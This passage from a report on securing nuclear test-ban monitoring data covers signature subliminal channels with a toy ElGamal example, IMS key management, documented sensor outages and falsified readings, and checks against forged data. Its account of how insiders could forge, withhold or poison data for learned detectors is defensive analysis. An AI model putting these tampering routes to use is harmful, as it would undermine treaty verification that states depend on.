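Simmons also found that a signature can carry a secret message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a plan the United States considered in 1978. Under the plan, the Soviet Union could have verified how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The plan needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

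If every message has two valid encrypted forms, the sender's choice between them conveys one secret bit. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, which would defeat the purpose of the plan. The United States never used the plan. Simmons attributed this to the cost rather than the hidden channel, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

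Some signature schemes have room for much longer secret messages. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a new random number for each signature, and Simmons showed that this number can be the secret message. Here is a toy version that uses the prime 23 and the base 5. The private key is 7, so the public key is the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17. The signer wants to sign the message 16 and hide the number 9. The first half of the signature is the remainder of 5^9, which is 11. The second half, y, has to satisfy

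16 = 7 × 11 + 9 × y

when both sides are divided by 22 and only the remainders count. This gives y = 3.

Anyone can check the signature (11, 3) by confirming that 17^11 × 11^3 and 5^16 both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. An accomplice who knows the private key 7 can also solve the signing equation for the 9, but to everyone else the signature looks like any other.

*Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) discusses such channels in the DSA, an American standard related to ElGamal's scheme. These channels are mainly an espionage risk for the host, since they do not change the readings. In the toy version, however, the accomplice has the private key and could also use it to forge data.

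### Sandia's advice for the monitoring network

By the early 1990s Sandia was building equipment for signing treaty data. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module for treaties between two or more states. *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor* describes a design that protects the data with signatures, protects the device with an enclosure that reveals break-ins, and guards against insiders with an authenticated two-way link.

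As negotiators were finishing the test-ban treaty, there was still no agreement on which threats the IMS needed protection from. In February, *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (1996), a Sandia report, proposed four system-level threats as a starting point for the design. In May, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations.

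In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (August 1996), Draelos examined the whole path from sensor to bulletin. Draelos recommended signing both the data that leave a station and the commands that reach it, protecting the sensors against tampering, and keeping a short-term archive at each station. Draelos also suggested that two people help produce each bulletin and that national data centres back up the IDC's archive, and warned that the IDC could be a single point of failure and that the parties still needed to agree on which threats to plan for and whom to trust.

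A year later, Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* set out a design for issuing and distributing keys without having to trust any single party with everything. Sandia then tested the equipment. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* reports that signing hardware worked both in a new system and when added to an existing one. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes adding signatures to the e-mails in which radionuclide stations send their results, and replacing a station's keys by remote command.

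*Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, 2000) reported that getting authentication right in practice had been "problematic", partly because operators and manufacturers had no detailed specifications. Before a station in Nevada was certified, Herrington and colleagues examined its signing equipment, including its physical security, intrusion alarms and software.

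### From sensor to verified record

In the arrangement that Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes, a seismic reading goes through these steps:

1. After the digitiser has turned the sensor's output into numbers, station equipment packs them into a data frame, a block that also reports the station's condition, including whether anyone has opened its vault or cabinet.
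2. A program computes a hash of the frame, which is a short code that changes if anything in the frame changes.
3. A security token, a device that keeps the private key inside it, signs the hash. The signature then travels with the frame.
4. The IDC and the national data centres look up the station's certificate, a signed statement that links the station to its public key, and check that nobody has revoked it.
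5. They compute the hash again and use the public key to check it against the signature. The IDC does not use data that fail this test for event detection.

Omura explains in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* why step 2 is safe. With a good hash function, it is virtually impossible to find two messages with the same hash, so an attacker cannot move a signature from one record to another. Resending an old frame also fails if the frame contains its recording time.

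If a station signs its data only at a central computer, the signature does not protect the data on the cables or radio links between the instruments and that computer. Some digitisers can sign the data themselves. The *CD1.1 User Manual* (2010) from Güralp Systems, a British maker of seismic instruments, describes one that can sign each channel separately or a whole frame, using a private key that never leaves the signing hardware.

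### Who approves the keys

A signature authenticates a station's data only if the public key used to check it belongs to that station. An official who could issue certificates without anyone else's approval could register their own public key under the station's name and sign false data with the matching private key.

In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe a procedure meant to prevent this. A team at the site generates the keys, and observers send the public key in signed messages to a key management centre, where a minimum number of authorised operators must approve the certificate. The designers considered threshold cryptography, in which several people must combine their parts of a key to sign anything, but there was no practical version for DSA, so they settled for an administrative rule.

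Crawford and Chadwick do not name the organisation and call its work environmental monitoring, but it is almost certainly the CTBTO. The organisation's stations around the world detect vibrations in the earth and oceans and substances in the air, and they send data to national and other centres. The signed frames and e-mails also match Sandia's descriptions of the IMS, and the project began in early 1999, when the IMS was under construction. The identification is still an inference, and the organisation may have changed the procedures since.

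Keys were to last at least five years, after which a station's current key would authenticate its replacement so that nobody could introduce a new one undetected. Stations would accept only signed commands. But the rule requiring more than one person to issue a command did not yet work, and a station without an up-to-date revocation list might accept commands from someone who no longer had the authority to give them.

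The system also took a lot of work. Staff who understood it thought it did its job but disliked the effort, while others considered the effort excessive. People who see little point in a security procedure are more likely to take shortcuts.

CTBTO still trains key operators. A three-day course in Vienna in April 2026 taught them to generate keys, request certificates and install them on station software and on digitisers from three manufacturers. States nominate the participants, so the host's own station staff may look after the keys in the IMS, whereas in Simmons's original problem the host was never supposed to control the signing key. A security token stops staff from copying the private key, but someone who controls the equipment around the token may still be able to make it sign false data.

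### How many stations sign, and with which algorithms

The CTBTO does not appear to have published the share of stations that sign their data. Crawford and Chadwick estimated it at a quarter to a third when they wrote, probably around 2003. It is likely to be much higher now, because 91% of the planned stations were certified at the end of 2025 and certification requires authentication, according to the 1999 demonstration for radionuclide stations.

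That percentage is only a rough guide. Herrington and colleagues note that a station could be certified once it "substantially" met the minimum requirements, so exceptions were possible. Certification also doesn't guarantee that every later frame has a valid signature, since equipment can fail and certificates can expire.

Crawford and Chadwick's organisation chose DSA over RSA, the other widely used signature method. Many governments worried about exporting encryption technology, and an RSA key can encrypt messages as well as sign them, whereas a DSA key is meant only for signatures. By 2014 Sandia National Laboratories listed ECDSA, an elliptic-curve version of DSA, along with the SHA-2 family of hash functions.

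Recent findings about RSA make the choice of DSA matter again. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers in California and France, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) explains that RSA signers add fixed data, called padding, to make forgery harder. This protection fails if an attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed. A forgery then takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key (split its large public number into primes). The other weakness lets an attacker who works on many keys at once factor each additional key with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Keys of 2,048 bits or more are not at risk.

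Neither finding affects the documented IMS signatures, because they use DSA and ECDSA, which do not use RSA's padding or depend on factoring. Other parts of the network, such as web portals or software updates, may use RSA, but their keys are probably longer than these if they follow current practice.

When the network began signing data, the DSA standard allowed keys of at most 1,024 bits, which is now considered too short. Someone who eventually worked out an old private key could alter an archived record from around 2003 and give it a valid signature. Such a change would have little effect on the live search for nuclear tests, but more on a detector trained on decades of recordings. States that kept their own copies could still expose the change.

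ECDSA will eventually need replacing too, because a large quantum computer could break it. In early December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

The replacement is harder to choose than it was a few months ago. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an algorithm developed by Anthropic has lowered the company's long-term confidence in two major standards designed to resist quantum computers, though the finding poses no practical threat to current systems. New signatures would also need more space. Crawford and Chadwick describe a data format that reserved 40 bytes in each frame for a signature, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new American standards, takes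 2,420 bytes.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that a certain key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since, but not that the record is true. If someone feeds the digitiser a recording of a quiet day instead of the sensor's voltage, the equipment will sign that recording with the correct time and a valid certificate. Similarly, a xenon sampler that receives clean air will send an authentic spectrum of clean air.

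Stations therefore need physical protection, which is probably the hardest part to get right. Sensors must be outdoors, underground or in the ocean, often far from the people who look after them. An intrusion switch reveals that someone has opened a vault, but not what they did inside. Such alarms often have innocent explanations, such as maintenance, and CTBTO carried out remote or on-site work at more than 130 stations in 2025. Crawford and Chadwick describe comparing alarms with published maintenance plans, which would catch an unexpected visitor but not an operator who tampers with the equipment during a scheduled visit.

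An operator could also misreport the instrument's sensitivity without altering the signal. If the stated sensitivity is twice the true value, the IDC will calculate half the real ground motion, and the event's magnitude at that station will be 0.3 too low (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). Magnitudes from other stations would differ, and a calibration might reveal the error. The CTBTO has software for calibrating seismic and acoustic stations against a reference system and in 2025 was preparing to integrate it with the software that stations run. But if the operator also runs the calibration, someone else has to check the reference system.

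Signing data close to the sensor leaves less room for tampering, but this is not always possible. Crawford and Chadwick mention installations deep underground and on the seabed where it was impractical to put the signing device at the point of measurement. Anyone who could reach the link between the sensor and the signing device could change the data before they were signed.

A stolen private key would be worse, because the thief could sign false data elsewhere and send them as if they came from the station. After discovering the theft, the CTBTO could revoke the certificate, but it might not know when the theft had happened. If the key was valid for five years and the training data covered ten, up to half of the station's training data could be in doubt. Revoking the certificate would not remove the effect of false data on a detector already trained on them. Engineers would have to find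 those data and retrain the detector without them.

An attacker without the key can still corrupt signatures so that they fail verification. Since the IDC does not use unverified data for event detection, this could remove a station from the automatic search. As with spoiled arrivals, this would matter most for small events that few stations recorded. The attack would be easy to notice, though, because the data centres get an alert when signatures fail.

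The other main safeguard is comparison with the rest of the network, which Sandia National Laboratories treats as a second form of authentication alongside signatures and physical security. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those of other stations. If a quiet recording replaced a station's live data, the station would seem to miss distant earthquakes that others had detected. Earthquakes are so frequent that a long substitution would be hard to hide, but a brief one might escape notice. For a xenon reading, there may be no second station to compare against.

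Crawford and Chadwick also argue that trust in the data depends on the number of stations, measuring methods, countries and people involved, all of which existed before the signatures. A signature lets others verify where a record came from, but they still need independent evidence that the measurement was right.

Learned detectors have a further gap after the IDC has verified the data. A station's signature covers the original frame, not the arrival time that an analyst later marks or the label "earthquake". An insider could change these later products, from which NET-VISA learns, without affecting any station signature. Draelos anticipated part of this problem by recommending that two people produce each bulletin and that bulletins have their own signatures if necessary. The IDC could also sign finished training sets, but this would only protect the labels from later changes, and any false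 label already in the set would also get a valid signature.

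## Recorded cases of false, hacked or missing sensor data

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker poisoning a learned detector in a nuclear monitoring network. However, sensors have gone silent at suspicious moments or reported values that cannot have been true. The published accounts of these cases mention no learned detectors, so the cases are evidence about the first step of an attack, interfering with the readings, and only indirectly about what a model would learn from them.

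| Case | What changed | Who had access | How people noticed | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, tests published in 2021 | Researchers cut off devices, intercepted data and later altered waveforms | The researchers, using their own equipment | They ran the tests themselves | Shown in a laboratory |
| Spain, 2021 | More than 300 of about 800 radiation sensors lost contact with the control centre | Two former maintenance workers, according to police | The network's operator alerted the police | Sabotage well established; the suspects' guilt alleged |
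| Russia, August 2019 | Five of seven radionuclide stations stopped sending data | The Russian Defence Ministry | Data stopped reaching Vienna | Outage certain; motive inferred |
| Chernobyl, February 2022 | About 40 radiation sensors seemed to record sharp rises | Ukrainian staff and Russian troops | Scientists found the readings physically implausible | Readings almost certainly false; fabrication unproven |

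### Earthquake data falsified in a laboratory

The National Observatory of Athens began testing the security of its equipment after an incident at one of its seismic stations. Michael Samios and colleagues tried standard attacks on several brands of seismograph, accelerograph (an instrument that records strong shaking) and satellite positioning receiver, all with their default settings. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (2021), they disabled devices for as long as an attack lasted and obtained usernames and passwords for some of them. They also intercepted readings sent through SeedLink, a transmission service that many seismologists use. The main weaknesses were unencrypted data, weak login checks and insecure default settings. Samios said such flaws are normal in connected devices costing $50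 or less, but these instruments cost many times more.

The team altered waveforms only in a follow-up experiment, which is not in the published paper. So there is good evidence that an intruder could cut off such a station or read its data, but weaker evidence of how convincingly they could alter its recordings.

An intruder could also change the information attached to a waveform without changing the waveform itself. The researchers' examples, quoted in GCN (2021), an American magazine about government technology, include the time, the station's name and the sampling rate. As a rough rule, a nearby earthquake is about 8 km away for every second between the arrival of its P- and S-waves, so a gap of 10 seconds means about 80 km. If the file gives twice the true sampling rate, the recording seems to last half as long, the gap shrinks to 5 seconds, and the earthquake appears to be 40 km away.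 An analyst locating the event would probably notice the conflict with other stations' data, but a program that cuts training examples out of one station's archive might not detect the error.

GCN contrasts this equipment with the IMS, whose encrypted links make data very difficult to alter on the way to Vienna. IMS stations also sign their data. Academics and other independent monitors may have neither protection, but learned detectors also use their data. NET-VISA's location prior relies on a global earthquake catalogue, and the large public training sets for phase pickers come mostly from national and university networks. An attacker who found the IMS too difficult could target one of these networks instead, though a single small network would contribute little to a global catalogue.

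### Spain's disconnected sensors

Spain's civil protection directorate runs a network that warns of abnormal radiation. It has 804 automatic stations spread almost evenly over the country, according to CSN, the national nuclear regulator. The stations report to a control centre and receive instructions from it by telephone, Security Affairs explains. Attackers sabotaged the network between March and June 2021. Over two months, they broke the connection between the control centre and more than 300 sensors, according to a police statement quoted by Gizmodo.

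The directorate alerted the police in June 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spanish Police Arrest Alleged Radioactive Monitoring Hackers*. The investigation took a year. Police analysed the communications of the sabotaged sensors and traced the break-in to the public network of a well-known hospitality business in central Madrid, as Vumetric's *Spain arrests suspected hackers who sabotaged radiation alert system* (2022) reports. They then arrested two people who had once been responsible for maintaining the sensor network through an outside contractor, but gave no motive. The Record's *Spanish police arrest two accused of hacking radioactivity alert system* adds that police believed the suspects' deep knowledge of the system made the attacks easier.

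The sabotage is hardly in doubt, but the arrests do not prove who did it. *Cyberattack on Radioactivity Alert Network*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), calls the two people arrested "alleged perpetrators". It also says the attack targeted both of the network's main components, so it went beyond cutting a few telephone lines.

How much protection Spain lost depends on which sensors lost their connections. With 804 stations spread over about 506,000 square kilometres, neighbouring stations are about 25 km apart. Losing 300 sensors would have increased that distance to only about 32 km if they were scattered evenly, but would have left a whole region without coverage if they were all in one place. The police described lost connections and no false readings, so a detector trained on the archive would find gaps. Those are easy to handle if the software leaves them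 blank. If it fills them with recent averages, the archive will contain two months of normal readings that no sensor recorded.

### Russia's silent stations after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 a missile engine exploded during a test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, and radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that four international monitoring stations detected an event at the time of the explosion. Two days later, Russian radionuclide stations began to stop sending data to the IMS. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven were sending data by 13 August. Two more had resumed by 20 August.

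The order of the failures attracted suspicion. Dubna and Kirov, the two stations closest to the blast, went offline first, just before the plume was expected to reach them. A simulation published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, showed it arriving on 10 and 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019).

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute in California, worked out how likely it was that five stations would fail independently within days of each other. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, gives the answer as "extraordinarily unlikely". A simple version shows why. If each station has one outage a year, starting on a random day, the chance that it fails in a given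 five-day period is 5/365, or about 1.4%. The chance that five of seven do is

21 × 0.0137⁵ ≈ 1 in 100 million,

where 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations out of seven.

The calculation rules out five separate breakdowns, but it cannot distinguish an order to stop transmitting from a shared fault, such as the network problem Russia gave as its explanation. The better evidence for an order is that the nearest stations stopped transmitting first and that the ministry controlling them had a reason to want them silent. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that the Defence Ministry both controls the stations and carried out the missile test. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov weakened the technical explanation when he said on 20 August that sending data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's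 business.

Some facts fit a cover-up less well. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reports that Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators when two stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, came back online and began sending their missing data. But both stations are far to the east of the blast, so their readings mattered least. Russia's weather service also published a list of isotopes found in nearby Severodvinsk. The isotopes showed that nuclear fission had taken place but, in Pollack's view, revealed little else about the engine. A government might well publish such a list while withholding the detailed measurements.

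Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the same institute, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results to Vienna. If so, the Dubna and Kirov readings could still have reached the archive later. Recipients would then have to judge data the operator had held for days or weeks, and valid signatures would not prove that the sampler had been drawing in outside air.

The outage did not hide the explosion, which four stations detected. Jeffrey Lewis, also at the Middlebury Institute, argued that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument is convincing for the blast but less so for its debris, which thins out as it travels. The lost readings could have been unusually valuable for training a machine-learning detector, because fresh fission products from a small reactor accident resemble those from a nuclear test and real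 examples are scarce. By withholding such readings, a host state can leave a gap in everyone's training data without falsifying anything.

### The radiation spikes at Chernobyl

Russian troops entered the exclusion zone around the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 24 February 2022. That day and the next, readings from radiation sensors across the zone rose sharply. Ukraine attributed the rise to heavy military vehicles stirring up contaminated soil, as the BBC's *Chernobyl* reported at the time, and most commentators accepted this explanation.

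In *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) found spikes at 39 of the 66 working sensors and calculated how much disturbed soil could raise a reading. In their extreme case, all the soil within 50 metres of a sensor, to a depth of 3 cm, stays in the air for an hour and blocks no radiation. Even this would raise the reading to no more than three times its usual level. The sensor at Ladyzychi, on a minor road about 30 km from the plant, had reported 576 times its usual level.

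A leak from the plant would not explain the pattern either. Radiation should have been highest near the source and spread with the wind. But one of the earliest spikes came from a sensor 17 km to the east, other high readings came from the west, and some sensors next to a spiking one showed no spike. By 28 February the sensors that had come back online were reporting normal levels. A team led by Ukraine's nuclear regulator later measured radiation on the ground where sensors had spiked and found no new contamination, according to Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024). It called the soil theory "barely plausible".

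So the readings were almost certainly false, but it is unclear how they became so. The sensors send their results by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl, and Wood and colleagues suggest that military activity disrupted reception there. As evidence, they cite the absence of a spike in Slavutych, a town to the east where a sensor with a cable connection serves as a backup. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because every sensor without a spike was offline when the highest readings came in.

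Security researcher Ruben Santamarta thinks somebody fabricated the Chernobyl radiation data. In Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?* (2024), he counts 63 spikes at 42 stations, which occurred at only 13 distinct times. The same network had shown no such spikes in April 2020, when the worst wildfires on record there lifted large amounts of radioactive caesium into the air. Journalist Kim Zetter also reports in Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* (2023) that readings from groups of 7, 9 or 11 sensors, miles apart, rose together and fell back within 30 minutes to two hours. Santamarta considers malicious code on the central server the most likely method, since altering the sensors one by one would have been far more work.

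The simultaneous jumps don't settle whether the data were fabricated, because all the readings pass through one base station, where a fault or deliberate tampering could affect distant sensors at the same moment. The direction of the errors seems to be stronger evidence, since garbled radio signals would presumably make some readings too low, and Wood and colleagues describe only rises. Santamarta also studied the sensors' electronics and judged electromagnetic interference extremely unlikely. France's radiation safety institute, however, attributed the spikes to a technical malfunction. Fabrication is a serious possibility, but nobody has ruled out a fault.

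It is also unclear who would have done it. Both sides had access to the server that day, and Zetter suggests a motive for each. Russia was claiming that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb at Chernobyl, while Ukraine might have wanted to alarm the West or influence where Russian soldiers went. The accounts also disagree about when the spikes began. Santamarta puts the start at 20:40 on 24 February, ten minutes after Ukraine's regulator acknowledged losing control of the site. Wood and colleagues report a first spike at 12:30, when Ukrainian staff may still have been in charge.

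The evidence that could have settled the matter is probably gone. Each sensor stores its last 12,800 readings, or about 533 days' worth at one an hour, so the readings from the invasion would have been overwritten by August 2023. Normal values in the sensors' memory would have shown that the error came later, but not which explanation was right, because both assume the sensors measured correctly. The server might have shown whether someone had inserted false values, but Ukrainian officials told Zetter that Russian soldiers had taken its hard drives. Some stations also had air filters that a laboratory could have checked, but workers apparently could not collect them during the occupation, or afterwards because of landmines.

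Unexplained readings like these can still harm a detector years later if they stay in the archive. The usual level at Ladyzychi was about 0.10 microsieverts per hour. If its readings normally vary by 0.01, the simple detector from the xenon example would raise an alarm at about 0.13. Refitting it on a year of hourly readings that included one false value of 60 would raise the alarm level to about 2.0, and the detector would then miss a real release that increased local radiation tenfold. Deleting the spike avoids this, but an engineer who believed the soil explanation would have had a reason to keep it as a genuine measurement.

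### Break-ins at the verification bodies

There is no publicly confirmed intrusion into the CTBTO's monitoring data. *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO* (Sudakov, 2025) indicates that the organization prepares for the loss of its systems. Backups would also help after an intrusion, if someone could tell which copy was made before it.

The IAEA has confirmed two incidents, and neither is known to have involved safeguards data. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than 100 experts who worked with the agency, and the IAEA acknowledged that one of its servers had been hacked (*UN nuclear agency reports being hacked*, 2012). The agency said the information came from an old server that it had already shut down (DW, *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012). The group later claimed to have confidential material as well. Lewis thought the stolen data concerned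 peaceful uses of nuclear energy and had nothing to do with inspections (The Forward, *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*).

The following year malicious software infected some IAEA computers. *UN atomic agency suffers 'malware' attack* (2013) quotes the agency's assurance that no data from its network had been affected, but the software did reach data on visitors' USB drives. That exposure was minor in itself, but inspectors and plant operators also have to exchange files, and a USB drive can carry data into or out of a closed network.

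A more recent attack, in March 2026, targeted Poland's National Centre for Nuclear Research. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Atom Becomes the Target* reports that the centre repelled it. The centre is a research institute and does not run a treaty monitoring network, so the case shows attackers' interest in nuclear organisations more than a threat to sensor data.

### Access, gaps and undiscovered tampering

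Nobody in the Spanish or Russian case seems to have needed to break any cryptography, because the Spanish suspects had maintained the system and the Russian ministry operated the stations. At Chernobyl, if anyone fabricated the readings, physical control of an office may have been enough. Measures against outsiders would have done little in any of these places, and a monitoring body cannot simply exclude the people who maintain and operate its equipment, because it needs them for tasks such as changing filters. In April 2026 the CTBTO held a course for Russian-speaking radionuclide station operators at Dubna, one of the stations that had stopped sending data. CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations* names the Defence Ministry's monitoring service as co-organiser.

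Withholding data is also much easier than forging them. A silent station attracts attention at once, but its operator can blame the network, and no one can disprove that from the missing data alone. To be convincing, forged readings must agree with neighbouring sensors, the weather and the physics of radiation. The Chernobyl spikes agreed with none of these, yet people accepted them as genuine for weeks, partly because there was an official explanation and the war occupied their attention. That would have been long enough for someone who only wanted to cause alarm. Poisoning a detection model takes longer, because the false readings must still look acceptable when engineers next refit it.

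All these cases came to light because hundreds of sensors disconnected, stations went quiet days after an explosion, or radiation seemed to rise several hundredfold. A forger who changed readings by a few per cent would leave no such conspicuous sign. Even a known intrusion may stay secret. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of United Nations servers in Geneva and Vienna, and top officials did not disclose it. The public learned of it from leaked documents in January 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Leaked Report Shows United Nations Suffered Major Cyberattack and Kept Quiet* (2020). The incident that prompted the Athens tests might also have gone unmentioned if the researchers had not decided to publish.

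The lack of a known poisoning case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. If each case of careful tampering had a 5% chance of ever becoming public, the chance that ten cases would all stay secret would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This calculation is not evidence that tampering has happened even once. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which is a guess. Operators could replace that guess with a measurement by planting harmless false readings in a test copy of their data and counting how many their staff and software find.

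## Tests of methods that find false data or limit its effect

Researchers have tested several methods for detecting false readings or limiting their harm to a model. Few of these tests involved a forger, who can study a method in advance and look for a way around it.

### Consistency between stations

A false arrival time will usually fit badly with the rest of the data, because a seismic event has only four unknowns (time, latitude, longitude and depth) and every station's record has to fit them. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes how a program finds these unknowns by starting from a trial location, calculating when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusting the location and time until the calculated arrivals match the measured ones as closely as possible.

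The misfit depends on the number of arrivals, because the program moves the event to partly fit a false one. In a least-squares fit with n arrivals, the share of the error that remains as misfit averages 1 − 4/n. The table applies this to a station that reports a wave 10 seconds late.

| Arrivals | Average misfit at the false station | What analysts can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 seconds | Nothing, because the wrong location fits perfectly |
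| 5 | 2 seconds | That something is wrong, but not which arrival |
| 6 | 3.3 seconds | Which arrival is wrong, if other errors are small |
| 12 | 6.7 seconds | Which arrival is wrong |
| 40 | 9 seconds | Which arrival is wrong, at a glance |

With five arrivals, analysts can leave out any one and the other four will fit perfectly, so they can't tell which one is false. With six, the remaining five agree only if analysts leave out the false one. Satellite navigation has the same problem. According to *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, a receiver needs four satellites to find its position, five to detect that one signal is faulty and six to exclude it.

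A misfit of 2 seconds might not look suspicious. Analysts can usually time a wave's arrival to within a second, but the National Research Council notes that wave speeds near the surface can differ from the standard model by 5% or more. For a wave that takes 50 seconds to cross 300 km of crust, a 5% difference changes the travel time by about 2.5 seconds.

Arrays help because they measure a wave's direction and slowness as well as its arrival time, so three arrays supply nine measurements instead of three. A host that forges one array's record controls three of the nine, and the other six can still locate the event, though less precisely. The Reviewed Event Bulletin requires three primary stations, and *International Data Centre* (2012) explains that their arrival times, directions and slownesses must all fall within limits set for each station.

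Data from three stations can be consistent and still point to the wrong location. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes an event detected by three neighbouring arrays, two in Norway and one in Finland. Software that compares new waveforms with old ones misclassified it as an aftershock of a large earthquake about 2,000 km away, because both places lay in the same direction from all three arrays. The researchers fixed the problem by also checking magnitudes and how widely the stations were spread around the event. The case involved no forged data, but it suggests that three stations in one region provide a weaker check than three on different continents.

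IDC analysts saved 47,553 events in 2024, of which 34,849 qualified for the Reviewed Event Bulletin, according to *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, 2025). Over the last five years, about 26.5% of saved events failed to qualify, most often because they lacked detections from three primary stations. These events stay in the Late Event Bulletin, on which NET-VISA is trained, so roughly a quarter of its training events have had less cross-checking than those in the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

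Nikolova and Spiliopoulos propose accepting events detected by two primary stations if their location is precise enough, which would add 10–17% to the reviewed bulletin. This would help include real events in the air and ocean, which are often detected by only two stations. It would also make a single forged record harder to contradict.

NORSAR's *Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011) describes a check that also uses evidence from stations that detect nothing. The researchers used past bulletins to estimate the magnitude at which each station detects half of all events in a given region. For any event on an automatic list, they could then work out which stations should have detected it.

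The software created one such event, in northwest Africa, by combining unrelated signals from four stations. Three of those stations had almost no chance of detecting a real event of that size there, while another station that reported nothing had a 98% chance. Someone who faked an event at a few stations would face the same check, and would have to explain why all the others had detected nothing.

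A host that wants to hide events could try to poison the estimate of what its station should detect. NORSAR estimated that ARCES detects half of the magnitude 3.81 events in one part of China. A hypothetical station with the same threshold and a spread of 0.3 magnitude units should detect about 95% of magnitude 4.3 events, so missing one would be suspicious. If its host suppressed enough detections over the years to raise the estimated threshold to 4.2, the expected rate would drop to 63% and a miss would look ordinary. The IDC also continuously calculates a threshold for each primary station from the station's data. Comparing the two thresholds might expose the change, because the station's noise would seem low enough for it to detect events that it kept missing.

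Comparing stations does not reveal an error that all of them share. In 1961 seismologists used a model of Nevada's crust to locate an explosion in New Mexico, the first American underground nuclear explosion outside Nevada. They calculated a depth of 130 km, which would normally identify an event as an earthquake with high confidence. An insider or software supplier who altered the IDC's travel-time model could cause a similar error without tampering with any station.

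### Recognising a station by its spectra

A radioactive plume may pass only one station, so radionuclide readings often can't be checked against those from other stations. In *Geolocating Particulate Filters from the IMS Based on Machine Learning*, Milbrath, Hagen and Svinth (2025), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tried using the spectrum alone to check whether it looks as if it came from the station that sent it. They collected more than 200,000 particulate spectra that 29 stations had recorded over five years, trained neural networks on a random 80% of them, and tested the networks on the rest.

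Milbrath and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 95%, a measure in which every station counts equally. Their slides give 97% for station classification. Three quite different types of neural network did about equally well, so the stations probably have recognisable fingerprints, which come partly from the mixture of isotopes on the filter and partly from the detector's electronics. When the networks were wrong, they usually chose a station in the same country or nearby.

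The type of error can also help identify its cause. Electronic faults tended to produce low-confidence classifications, while an unusual mixture of isotopes led the networks to assign spectra to the wrong station with high confidence. The plan is for software to flag such spectra for people to examine. At 95% accuracy, the 73 particulate stations certified by the end of 2025 would produce three or four mismatches a day, which a small team could handle.

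The accuracy may be slightly overstated. One spectrum a day from each of 29 stations would total about 53,000 over five years, so the data set must contain several per station per day, perhaps including repeated measurements of the same filter. A random split would put some of these repeated measurements in the training set and near-copies of them in the test set.

Because the split was random, the test also doesn't show how well the networks recognise spectra recorded later. A forger could exploit this by changing a station's spectra slowly. Milbrath and colleagues list drift as a risk, for example when a station gets a new detector, and recommend automatic retraining. But a model that retrains on a forger's gradual changes will learn them, as the water plant detector did. Without retraining, the model would eventually flag the forgery, but it would also flag every legitimate change of equipment.

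A forger who imitates the station would probably get past the check. The easiest way is to resend one of the station's own old spectra, which reflects its usual isotopes and electronics. Removing one small peak from a genuine spectrum may also work, since nearly all of its 8,192 channels would stay the same. Analysts could catch an exact copy by comparing each spectrum with the archive, because two measurements never have identical random noise.

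The fingerprint would be more useful against someone without access to the station's past data. For example, someone who stole a signing key might simulate a spectrum that has the right isotopes but does not match the station's electronics. Milbrath and colleagues describe only ordinary faults and mix-ups, so it is still unknown how often the check would catch such a forgery.

### Berkeley Lab's randomised tamper tests

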